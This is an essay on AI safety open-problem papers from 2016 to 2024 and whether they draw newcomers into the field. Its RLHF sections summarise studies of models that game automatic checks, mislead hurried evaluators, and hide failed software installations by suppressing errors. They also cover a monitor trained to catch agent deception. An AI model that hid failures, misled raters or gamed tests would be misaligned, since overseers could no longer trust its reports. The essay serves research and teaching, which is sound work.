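# Open-problem papers on the safety of large language models as entry points for newcomers

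## What an open-problem paper is, and what the lists of 2016 and 2021 did

An open-problem paper is a research paper built around a structured list of unsolved problems, with background on each. Mathematicians have written such lists for more than a century. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, the best-known early example dates from 2016, and a successor followed in 2021. Since 2023, three much longer papers have listed open problems for large language models, the text-trained neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The 2023 paper covers training these models on human ratings, the 2024 paper covers their alignment and safety in general, and the 2025 paper covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Such papers are meant partly to draw new people into the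 work, and the lists of 2016 and 2021 have a reputation for doing so.

An open-problem paper differs from a survey, which organises what researchers already know, from a position paper, which argues for a claim, and from a set of starter exercises, which gives beginners small practice tasks, often with known answers. These categories overlap. Dario Amodei, joint lead author of the 2016 list, called it an "agenda paper" in Conn's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), an interview transcript, and described it as a review of existing work combined with an agenda for what to do next. A rough test is whether the paper would still serve its purpose without its list of problems, as a survey would.

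Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Before 2016, many of the people worried about aligning very capable future systems worked outside machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls them the "futurist community", names the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among them, and notes that they had not focused much on modern machine learning. Machine learning researchers had their own literature on robustness and related topics, scattered across subfields. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said that he had found the safety writers too abstract to act on, and that the machine learning community largely thought AI safety was about machines malevolently attacking their creators.

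That split is less sharp now that large AI companies run safety teams and funders pay for safety work at universities, but it still matters whom a list reaches. A newcomer is anyone starting safety research, from a first-year doctoral student to a professor changing subject. The term "outside academic" is narrower and means a university researcher with no earlier safety publications and no tie to a safety organisation or funder. A researcher counts as recruited if they take up a safety problem and would not have done so without the list, but not if they only cite it.

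### Five problems, then four

The 2016 paper had six authors, at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had four, including John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also co-written the 2016 paper.

| List | Problem | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Avoiding negative side effects | A cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that way is faster |
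| 2016 | Avoiding reward hacking | A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess switches off its own vision |
| 2016 | Scalable oversight | A robot must tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without asking about every object |
| 2016 | Safe exploration | A robot trying out mopping strategies puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| 2016 | Robustness to distributional shift | Habits that a robot learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor |
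| 2021 | Robustness | A self-driving car meets a stop sign printed on a shirt |
| 2021 | Monitoring | A face-recognition lock has a hidden flaw that opens the door to anyone wearing one particular piece of jewellery |
| 2021 | Alignment | An agent in a boat-racing game scores highly by going the wrong way and ramming other boats |
| 2021 | External safety | Insecure ordinary software lets an attacker take control of a machine learning system |

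Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They sorted their problems by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has written down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns cases where the designer knows the right objective but checking it often is impractical. Safe exploration and distributional shift concern a system that has the right objective but does harm because it is still learning or has learned from the wrong data.

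The section on side effects shows how the paper turns a worry into a problem a student could work on without a theory of superintelligence. Suppose a robot should move a box without disturbing anything else. Its programmer could subtract a penalty from its reward in proportion to d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the room, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. But a robot with that penalty would resist all change, including changes that people make. A better baseline is the state that would have followed if the robot had acted passively, under some "null" policy. It is hard to define such a policy, though, because stopping abruptly while carrying a heavy box is not passive. The results may also depend on how the programmer represents the room. A spinning fan could count as a constant environment under one representation and a constantly changing one under another. The paper also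 proposes experiments, such as training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that its confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech.

The stated goal of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was to point to problems "ready for experimentation today", and it argued that the discussion did not need extreme scenarios, which could make it needlessly speculative. Olah (2016) made the same case in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper. The intended reader was plainly a machine learning researcher who had so far avoided the subject.

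Hendrycks and colleagues presented their list as a revision of the 2016 list with five years of hindsight. They added problems that had come with large pretrained models, including unplanned abilities. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned arithmetic though nobody had trained it to calculate. They called their four areas "ready for research" and wrote that they expected most readers to be technical machine learning researchers. They were also more open than their predecessors about wanting a bigger field. They argued that early in development, designers make most of the decisions that determine a system's safety, so the research has to start early, and that a larger research community would give regulators ready-made solutions to require.

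### Whether the lists brought people in

There is some first-hand evidence of the 2016 list's effects, most of it from its authors and their employers. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016), Greg Brockman and Paul Christiano, one of its six authors, wrote that they hoped the problems would inspire more people to work on safety, at OpenAI or elsewhere. They also wrote that some of the problems were already going into Gym, OpenAI's software for testing reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error from rewards). The problems were therefore put to use quickly, but by a company whose staff had helped to write the list.

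The closest thing to direct evidence that the paper recruited people is a remark by Amodei two months after publication. In the interview that Conn published, he said that since he had moved from Google to OpenAI, "a number of people" had told him they wanted to work on these topics, some of them new to machine learning and some with years of experience in it. He also said the paper was received more warmly than he had expected, even by Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term AI risk. His account is good evidence that the paper made the subject respectable, but weak evidence of recruitment, because the people are unnamed, they had expressed interest but not yet done any work, and they were talking to someone at a laboratory that many of them might have wanted to join.

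A year later, in July 2017, OpenAI had about 55 staff, and Amodei told Wiblin that its safety team consisted only of himself and Christiano, with a third person due within weeks. Some colleagues now saw how one could do safety research, while others replied that this was ordinary machine learning and that they could not see the connection to human-level AI. Amodei thought the shortage was of very strong machine learning talent, not of people in the AI community who cared about safety. If he was right, the list could help mainly by persuading skilled people that the work was proper machine learning, which is also how he presented it in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a set of notes from the same month.

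People already working in the field did most of the follow-up research. The first big result that Amodei pointed to was a 2017 paper on learning a goal from human preferences, an ancestor of the method that the 2023 open-problem paper examines. Two of its six authors had co-written the 2016 list, and all six worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. The list clearly influenced *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (November 2017), which released nine small test worlds for safe behaviour and credited a recent shift towards empirical testing, citing the list. But its authors included Victoria Krakovna, who had given feedback on the list before publication, Jan Leike, who had co-written the preferences paper, and Laurent Orseau, who in 2016 had published on how to interrupt an agent safely. *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of environments for safe exploration, came from OpenAI, whose researchers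 had co-written the list.

In a January 2017 talk, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, Amodei (2017) went through the five problems and showed examples of three of them in Universe, software that let agents play thousands of browser games. Universe was meant to give researchers a shared test bed, but by July OpenAI was winding it down because its design made experiments hard to run.

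In the week *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was published, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it in a post of the same name for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), as a guide to the research the organisation would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of the funder. An academic who took up reward hacking in 2017 may have been drawn by interest in the problem or by the prospect of funding.

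One of the 2016 authors later described the paper more modestly than its reputation suggests. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the co-founders of the AI company Anthropic, he calls it "almost a kind of political project". He says the aim was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He spoke to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He now thinks the problems were not really the right ones, but values the paper as an exercise in building consensus. His account fits the evidence better than the recruitment story does. The paper made safety something a machine learning researcher could discuss without embarrassment, which may well have brought people in later, in ways nobody recorded.

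The belief that the 2021 list brought newcomers into the field is based on the paper's reputation. The paper argues well for the larger safety community its authors wanted, but that isn't evidence of who joined.

### The objection from real accidents

A different complaint is that the lists send people to the wrong problems. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, took three of the five problems from 2016 and set them beside things that had actually gone wrong. (To judge by its references, they wrote this short workshop paper around 2020.)

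Their best example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In the terms of the 2016 list, this was a failure of safe exploration, because the company was collecting training data on public roads. It might also be called a failure of supervision, because the human operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that they rarely did, and it blamed an "inadequate safety culture". A safeguard also went unused in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The driver could have overridden the car at any moment, and investigators named over-reliance on automation among the causes.

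Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. A new drug changed lung cancer treatment because of a trial with 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change the system's recommendations. Their example for side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' viewing records. They argue that describing such effects as unintended misses the point, because companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it on behalf of people with less power.

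Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research needs a sociotechnical framing, which covers the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself. They want researchers to derive their problems from real cases and to let affected groups help set the requirements. The Uber and Tesla cases are strong evidence for their argument. The Netflix case is weaker, because Amodei and colleagues had limited themselves to accidents and named privacy, fairness and policy as separate topics that they supported. The Tesla software also failed to tell a white lorry from the sky, which looks much like distributional shift, a problem that Raji and Dobbe did not examine. A handful of cases chosen to fit an argument can show that a vocabulary leaves out some harms, but not what share of the harm it leaves out.

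The 2016 authors seem not to have replied directly. The closest answer is the "external safety" section of the 2021 list, where Hendrycks and colleagues accept that machine learning systems "do not exist in a vacuum" and that policy work will be integral to safe deployment. Their proposals are still machine learning projects, such as tools to find software vulnerabilities and to improve political leaders' forecasts, because those are what their expected readers could build. That would hardly satisfy the critics. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, extended the argument to the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and rejects the assumption that safety problems can be solved, arguing that they need continual management and repair. Its suggestions include senior safety posts and rewards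 for habitual critics inside a company. If the paper is right, a list of open problems is a questionable format. The format also limits who will respond, since an expert in accident investigation or labour law would find little to work on in the 2016 list.

### Why recruitment is hard to show

It is hard to show that a list recruited someone, because nobody can observe what that person would have done without it. The timing makes even a guess unusually hard, because other developments could have drawn the same researcher into safety work in the same year. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014, and a 2015 open letter on making AI beneficial had gathered 8,600 signatures. Laboratories were forming safety teams, funders were looking for projects, and machine learning as a whole was growing fast.

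Citations do not show whether a list drew new people to its problems. Several problems on the 2016 list already had a literature, so someone who had worked on robustness for years could cite the list and continue the same work. Counts of conference papers can show that new people arrived, but not why. Asking researchers directly is better, though people tend to remember one turning point when there were several influences. The most convincing design would compare problems on a list with similar problems left off it, before and after publication.

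The 2016 list allows one such comparison, with a topic it left out. Amodei told Wiblin that the paper had not discussed transparency, or why a neural network does what it does. The topic got only one line, among related issues. It still grew, and by 2025 mechanistic interpretability was large enough to have its own open-problem paper. The comparison is imperfect because Chris Olah, the list's other lead author, was already working on the subject and kept promoting it. But a topic could evidently attract researchers without being one of the list's five problems.

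## The 2023 paper on training from human feedback

The 2017 paper on learning a goal from human preferences led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. By 2023 it was the main method for turning a raw language model into a chatbot, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used it. Their chatbots still made up facts, revealed private information and told users what they wanted to hear. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues wrote that research and product teams knew about many of these problems, but that little public work had set them out systematically. Their paper, which has 32 authors, mostly at universities, was an attempt to do so.

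Some of the material had first circulated on internet forums. In the comments on the paper's announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a reader wrote that they had mostly seen short, informal answers about what was wrong with RLHF. A co-author replied that an earlier forum post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, another co-author, had influenced the paper's design. That post was probably *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, whose author admits to being too confused to reduce the list to two or three main problems. The 2023 paper presented this kind of material in a form that university researchers could cite. The same reader was sure that the paper would "spark future research" because it named separate problems that people could tackle.

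### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts with a language model already trained on web text. Casper and colleagues write this base model as π_θ, where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a policy because it determines which action to take. RLHF is appealing because people can often recognise a good answer even when they could not write one or define "good" in a formula.

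The developers first collect feedback. They take outputs from the base model, show them to people and record the verdicts:

y = f(H, x, ε)

Here x is an example, typically a pair of replies; H is the human who judges them; ε is random noise; and y is the feedback, such as a vote for the first reply. The formula treats all evaluators as one person with consistent preferences, a simplification the authors criticise in their appendix.

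Next, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the verdicts. The reward model, r̂_φ, gives any output a score. Training looks for the parameters φ that minimise

L(D, φ) = Σ ℓ(r̂_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ_r(φ)

D is the set of examples and verdicts. The loss ℓ is large when the scores disagree with a verdict, and λ_r is a regulariser, a term that discourages the reward model from fitting the data too closely.

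Suppose evaluators compare answer A with answer B 100 times and prefer A 60 times. Developers commonly assume that the probability of preferring A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. Without the regulariser, the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the observed 60%, which happens when A scores about 0.41 more than B. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1.41 and 1 fit as well as scores of 0.41 and 0.

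Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the base model. They look for new parameters, θ_new, that maximise

R(θ_new) = E[r̂_φ(x) + λ_p(θ, θ_new, x)]

E stands for the average over outputs x from the new policy. The term λ_p is usually a penalty that grows as the new policy drifts from the base model. Without it, language models often learn to write nonsense that the reward model scores highly. In the example, the policy would produce A more often and B less often until the penalty outweighed the gain in score.

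Casper and colleagues use the same proportions to show how a reward model can fit evaluators' votes and still favour the worse option. Suppose A is always worth 1 to evaluators. B is worth 10, but they notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise treat it as worth 0. They will prefer A in 60 of 100 comparisons, so training will favour A, although B is worth more on average.

### Twenty-three problems in two classes

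The core of the paper is a list of 23 problems. The authors sort them by the part of RLHF in which they arise and label each one "tractable" or "fundamental".

| Part of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental | An example from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | A malicious evaluator rewards harmful behaviour whenever a trigger phrase appears (tractable) |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society (fundamental) |
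| Policy | 4 | 2 | Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied (tractable) |
| Joint training of reward model and policy | 2 | 0 | The policy produces the data that trains the reward model, so errors can build up (tractable) |
| Total | 13 | 10 | |

The paper calls a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, so developers have to avoid RLHF or compensate with other safety measures. A problem is tractable if better RLHF could reasonably deal with it. The sentence that explains this distinction is apparently missing a "not", so it says that RLHF can fully solve the fundamental problems, but the paper's discussion section makes the intended meaning clear. The labels don't measure difficulty, and a student who took "tractable" to mean "easy" could pick a very hard topic.

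Appendix B gives a short reason for each label, and the authors call five of the 23 problems "marginal". Human carelessness, for example, counts as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks would reduce it, though nothing will eliminate it. Poor generalisation by reward models counts as fundamental because no finite sample covers every possible input, but the authors add that better sampling can and should help.

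Other reasons are less convincing. The authors label vulnerability to adversarial attack tractable while conceding that no one has yet achieved guaranteed robustness against realistic attacks. They call evaluating reward models "difficult and expensive" but tractable, because developers can carry out thorough and expensive evaluations. The fundamental class also mixes two kinds of problem that someone choosing a research topic would want to tell apart. A different training method might avoid some of them, such as the gaming of a learned reward model. But no method can satisfy groups of people who want incompatible things, which the authors themselves describe as a limitation of alignment in general.

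The list is also written for readers who already know the area. A complete beginner would do better to start with *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann et al., 2025), which explains how the parts of the method fit together, with the most detail on robotics and control.

### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

One problem the paper classes as tractable is partial observability, which means that evaluators do not see everything that matters. In its example, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from evaluators who watched flat images of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it, because the evaluators could not tell the difference. The reward model had learned to score how the scene looked from one angle.

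This entry gives a newcomer a cause, a memorable case and a warning that evaluators with too little time are in much the same position as those with too little information. An appendix adds useful notation, a function v that turns the model's output into what the human sees. Appendix B suggests showing evaluators everything the policy can observe as a remedy, though the authors admit that this may be hard to present in an understandable form.

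The entry, however, has no definition of the failure, no measure of its severity, no test environment and no proposed experiment like those in the 2016 list. The source of the robot hand example is also hard to trace, because Casper and colleagues credit it to a 2020 work by Victoria Krakovna and others, whereas later authors trace it to a 2017 OpenAI post.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) supplied most of what was missing. It models a policy that sees the full course of events and an evaluator who sees only some observations. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and rates the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF then maximises how good the behaviour looks on average (J_obs) rather than how good it is (J).

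Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both by comparing the policy RLHF chooses with the truly best policy. In "deceptive inflation", evaluators overestimate the chosen policy by more, which makes it look better. In "overjustification", evaluators underestimate the chosen policy's work by less, but the work itself is worse. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much they have done and leaves no time to plan what comes next. They prove that if the best-looking policy and the truly best policy are different, and the events fully determine what the evaluator sees, RLHF's choice must show at least one of the two failures.

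In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. An evaluator who sees a log without errors has to guess whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never tried to install the software. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate a hidden failure higher than a visible one, so the assistant learns to hide failures.

A developer could try to correct for this by modelling what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers what the evaluator wants. In other cases, several different goals would produce the same ratings, so more ratings of this kind can't distinguish them. The researchers ran four tests with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, and the corrected version chose the right one in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. These are toy problems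 without a language model, so the paper is valuable mainly for its definitions and proofs.

The work also gives reason to doubt the "tractable" label. Showing evaluators everything would solve the problem, but Lang and colleagues have in mind software agents whose logs run to thousands of lines, too many for anyone to read carefully for every rating. The problem then becomes one that Casper and colleagues list as fundamental, that humans cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well.

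Lang and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as a review that includes "a brief discussion" of partial observability. This description is fair, and it does not suggest that the list gave them the idea. They also had ties to the safety field. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a safety research group at Berkeley, hosted Leon Lang for part of the project, and the funder Open Philanthropy supported both him and the centre. One co-author, Anca Dragan, had been an adviser on the 2023 list.

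Later researchers could start from Lang's formal version. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends it to cases where the developer's understanding of the evaluator's beliefs may itself be incomplete. *RLHS* (2025) contrasts its approach with Lang's analysis, which stops at the end of the conversation. It deals with how users fare afterwards and with feedback they give in hindsight.

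### Evaluators who can be misled

The paper classes the neighbouring problem as fundamental. Reward models learn what people approve of, which is not always what is true or good for them, so a policy can raise its score by sounding confident, flattering the evaluator or agreeing with them. Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF will encourage misleading behaviour whenever it fools the people giving the ratings. Appendix B explains the classification by saying that nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, especially when training rewards exploiting it.

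This gives a newcomer a clear hypothesis to test. But the entry relies partly on press reports of odd chatbot behaviour, and contains no evidence that ordinary training makes people worse at judging a model's answers. It also does not say how to measure the effect. A researcher needs tasks with known right answers that hurried evaluators will often miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found two such tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers compared the same models before and after reinforcement learning.

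| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests as the reward | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely better at the tasks, but they fabricated more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote code that was harder to read. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness. Those models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often.

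*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts by Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri with Micah Carroll as adviser, has since cast serious doubt on the reading result. They examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. When they switched to a newer model, supplied the full passages and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return.

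In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argued that popular training software often cuts texts short and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real evaluators, who have no time to check long documents.

The critics have the stronger argument on the reading task. The original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions, which most developers would see as faults to fix. But the critics re-ran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They found milder cuts in the programming task and wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of that result. They also accept the general claim that optimising for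 human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The dispute makes the two entries on the 2023 list harder to tell apart. A reward model that is not given the passage is a case of partial observability, and the effect disappeared in an experiment that supplied the passage. Wen and colleagues, who set out to confirm a fundamental problem, may therefore have partly demonstrated a tractable one.

The link to the list is closer here than in Lang's case. Wen and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for the "fundamental challenge" of collecting accurate feedback and write that they "systematically validate this concern". Still, the way into this work was mostly through people already in the field. Samuel Bowman, Ethan Perez and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote Wen's paper. Bowman and Perez had given feedback on the 2023 paper before publication, and Steinhardt had co-written both earlier lists.

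Jiaxin Wen comes closest to being a newcomer. He was a master's student at Tsinghua University and, according to his website, led the development of a series of large dialogue models. The site also lists a 2024 paper on helping people to supervise AI systems, so he was not entirely new to safety. According to his MATS page, he studied deception arising from RLHF during the summer 2024 round of MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors. Perez was one of his mentors. The list may have helped to shape the question, but MATS, with its experienced supervisors, is the more likely reason he worked on it.

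### How well the list fits training in 2025 and 2026

Since 2023, developers have moved much of their reinforcement learning to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as calculations with known results or code that has to pass tests. These tasks don't need the first two steps of RLHF, which are collecting human ratings of outputs and fitting a reward model to them. The policy maximises the checker's score instead of r̂_φ(x).

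By a rough count, seven of the 23 problems carry over directly. These are the six that concern the policy, plus reward hacking, which was already on the 2016 list. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is good evidence for reward hacking, because its training reward was an automatic check that the model passed by meeting the two simplest tests for each problem. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training. An automatic check removes the human evaluator's weaknesses only if the check is thorough.

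In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on such checks in its production training environments then became misaligned in other ways, an effect the 2023 list does not single out. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up on this work and released their code and models, so newcomers have more to start from here than with any entry on the list.

Partial observability can now also arise when an agent spends hours searching the web, running programs and editing files, but the checker looks only at the final result. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat this as the problem that Lang and colleagues described. They train a second model, a monitor, to read the agent's full record and point out deception. A third model, the verifier, checks each accusation, and the agent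 loses reward for those it confirms. With small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in a role-playing test by 26% more than the best alternative. They prove that the method leads to honest behaviour even with a fallible verifier, provided its errors are small and the penalties outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving.

Many things people want from a chatbot, such as tactful advice or a sensible refusal, cannot be checked automatically. Developers still rely on people or other models to rate these, and the rest of the list still applies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI responses, then secretly showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They failed to notice in 91% of cases, and many justified a choice they had not made. Replacing the people with AI judges did not solve the problem. Most of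 the 15 models tested noticed when told calmly that they had chosen the other response, but under explicit pressure the typical model gave up its original choice about nine times in ten. Casper and colleagues had warned that AI feedback could not be a complete solution, since someone first has to align the model that gives it.

Wu works at a business school and argues from decades of psychology experiments on how people explain their own choices. Of the researchers who have worked on these problems, Wu seems closest to the kind of outside academic an open-problem paper might be meant to attract. But Wu could have come to the subject through psychology, without being prompted by the list.

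The paper also proposes 11 kinds of information that companies using RLHF should disclose to the public or to auditors. Five concern the feedback, including how the company chose and trained its evaluators and how it checked their consistency. Two concern the reward model, one concerns testing the policy, and three concern wider safeguards such as audits, expected failures and plans for monitoring after release. When a LessWrong reader asked whether the case for transparency was specific to RLHF, one of the authors agreed that the main benefits were not, but said some of the items were. The RLHF-specific items are now the most outdated. A company could report on all 11 without explaining how it built its automatic checks or how often its models had learned to exploit them.

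## The 2024 agenda of 18 challenges and 200 questions

The 2023 paper examined a single training method. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tried to cover almost everything that makes it hard to show that a language model is safe. Their paper, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, describes 18 challenges and poses 214 numbered research questions in about 100 pages of main text. They call the challenges "foundational" because assuring safety and alignment would be very difficult without overcoming them. Assurance, as they use the term, means any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, such as tests of its behaviour, explanations of its internal workings or responsible practices at the company that builds it.

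| Category | Challenges | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Learning from the prompt; measuring capabilities; effects of scale; reasoning; agents; groups of agents; trade-offs between safety and performance | 68 |
| Development and deployment methods | Pretraining; fine-tuning; evaluation; interpretability; jailbreaks and prompt injection (inputs that get round a model's restrictions); data poisoning | 63 |
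| Sociotechnical challenges | Choice of values; malicious use; untrustworthy systems; economic disruption; governance | 83 |

The chapters on scientific understanding cover basic facts about language models that nobody has explained. For example, a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers disagree about whether it is matching patterns it learned earlier or running something like a learning algorithm. Until they know, it is hard to predict what a cleverly written prompt could make a model do. The chapters on methods describe the tools developers use to train, test and secure models.

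The sociotechnical challenges require expertise from outside AI, and Anwar and colleagues argue that these challenges would remain even if researchers solved all the technical ones. They list their technical focus among the paper's limitations, since 13 of the 18 challenges are fully technical. But the questions are more evenly spread, with 34 on governance alone.

### Written for a first-year doctoral student

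Because the paper is so long, Anwar and colleagues start with a reader's guide. They suggest reading the introduction, looking through the summary tables and then choosing any chapter, since each one is self-contained. Each chapter explains why its problem matters, reviews earlier work, points out gaps and ends with numbered questions. The companion website lists each question with the part of the paper that explains it.

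According to the guide, the paper's main purpose is to help junior researchers and newcomers find something to work on. The technical chapters assume roughly the knowledge of a first-year graduate student in machine learning or language processing. Each question is meant to be about the right size for a dissertation.

Krueger (2024), the paper's last author, also described its typical intended reader as a first-year doctoral student new to the safety of language models. The description appears in a post with the same title as the paper, which he wrote with Usman Anwar for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. Anwar, who had conceived and led the project, was then in the second year of a doctorate under Krueger's supervision, only a year or so ahead of that reader.

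Anwar and colleagues also offer reasons to work on these problems that don't depend on worrying about AI. They point out that many of the problems are interesting in their own right, and they invite readers who just want a good question about language models. The paper is also partly a rebuttal of a complaint common among academics since the success of large language models, that important research now takes resources only companies have. It describes alignment and safety as "ripe fields for contributions by academic researchers".

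The sociotechnical part matches each challenge with relevant fields for readers from other disciplines. An economist or political scientist can go straight to the chapter on economic disruption, which assumes only general familiarity with language models.

### Leaving out speculative problems

Anwar and colleagues prioritized problems that are "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)", ready for research and relevant to current or forthcoming models. They refer readers to other papers for more speculative dangers. They also leave out several established lines of safety research, including theoretical work on the nature of agency and attempts to build provably safe AI systems.

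In their forum post, Krueger and Anwar say that the agenda is not focused on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes such as human extinction. They add that this subject and mainstream work on language models increasingly overlap. Researchers who find extreme scenarios unconvincing can therefore use the agenda, as they can the 2016 list. Students who came to the field because of those scenarios have to work out which of the 214 questions concern them, though the post names the chapters most relevant to the forum's readers.

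One of these is the chapter on trade-offs between safety and performance, a subject that Krueger considers central to existential risk. Training an assistant to be more harmless, for instance, can make it less helpful. Many researchers call this kind of loss an "alignment tax". Anwar and colleagues avoid the phrase because it conflates safety with alignment and implies that developers who accept this loss will get alignment in return.

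A commenter on Krueger and Anwar's post replied that the term "safety-performance trade-off" has much the same fault. People may conclude from it that developers already know how to make a system safe if they accept worse performance, and that doing so would put no hard limit on what the system could do. The commenter did not think this mattered for the safety of language models in the near term, but worried that it might mislead people in governance, most of whom will never read the paper's caveats. The commenter suggested referring instead to a trade-off between performance and the "lower bound on risk", presumably the lowest risk achievable at a given level of performance.

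Krueger found this point very interesting. He said he had introduced the term in slides that used a paperweight as an example of an "AI system" that maximises safety. He still thought the term was acceptable but hoped someone would find a better one.

The paperweight example seems to support the commenter. A paperweight is safe because it does nothing, so it can't teach a developer how to make a useful system safer. Krueger and the commenter seem to agree on the substance, since Krueger also writes that nobody can provide high levels of assurance for the most advanced systems and that this will probably remain so. The paper also leaves open whether the trade-offs are fundamental. But wording matters more in a paper for newcomers than in one for specialists, because newcomers may not have met the idea elsewhere.

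### Crowded and neglected topics

Krueger and Anwar wrote that safety researchers, especially junior ones working on language models, were "clustering around a few research agendas or problems", such as mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight and jailbreaking. They thought this unwise because nobody can know in advance which line of research will succeed, and they hoped the agenda would make neglected problems more accessible. They gave no figures to show the clustering, so the claim relies on their knowledge of the field.

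This aim differs from recruitment, since a student who moves from jailbreaking to data poisoning makes safety research more varied but no larger. The post asked people who already read an alignment forum to spread out across topics, whereas the paper calls on machine learning researchers in general.

Krueger and Anwar list training-data attribution, which means tracing a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it most, among the problems they call neglected. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice, its developers could use attribution to look for the text responsible. Anwar and colleagues report that most existing methods do not scale well to large models and often miss relevant examples. It is also unclear how to apply these methods to a model trained in several stages, and whether filtering data based on evidence from a small model would improve the alignment of a larger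 one.

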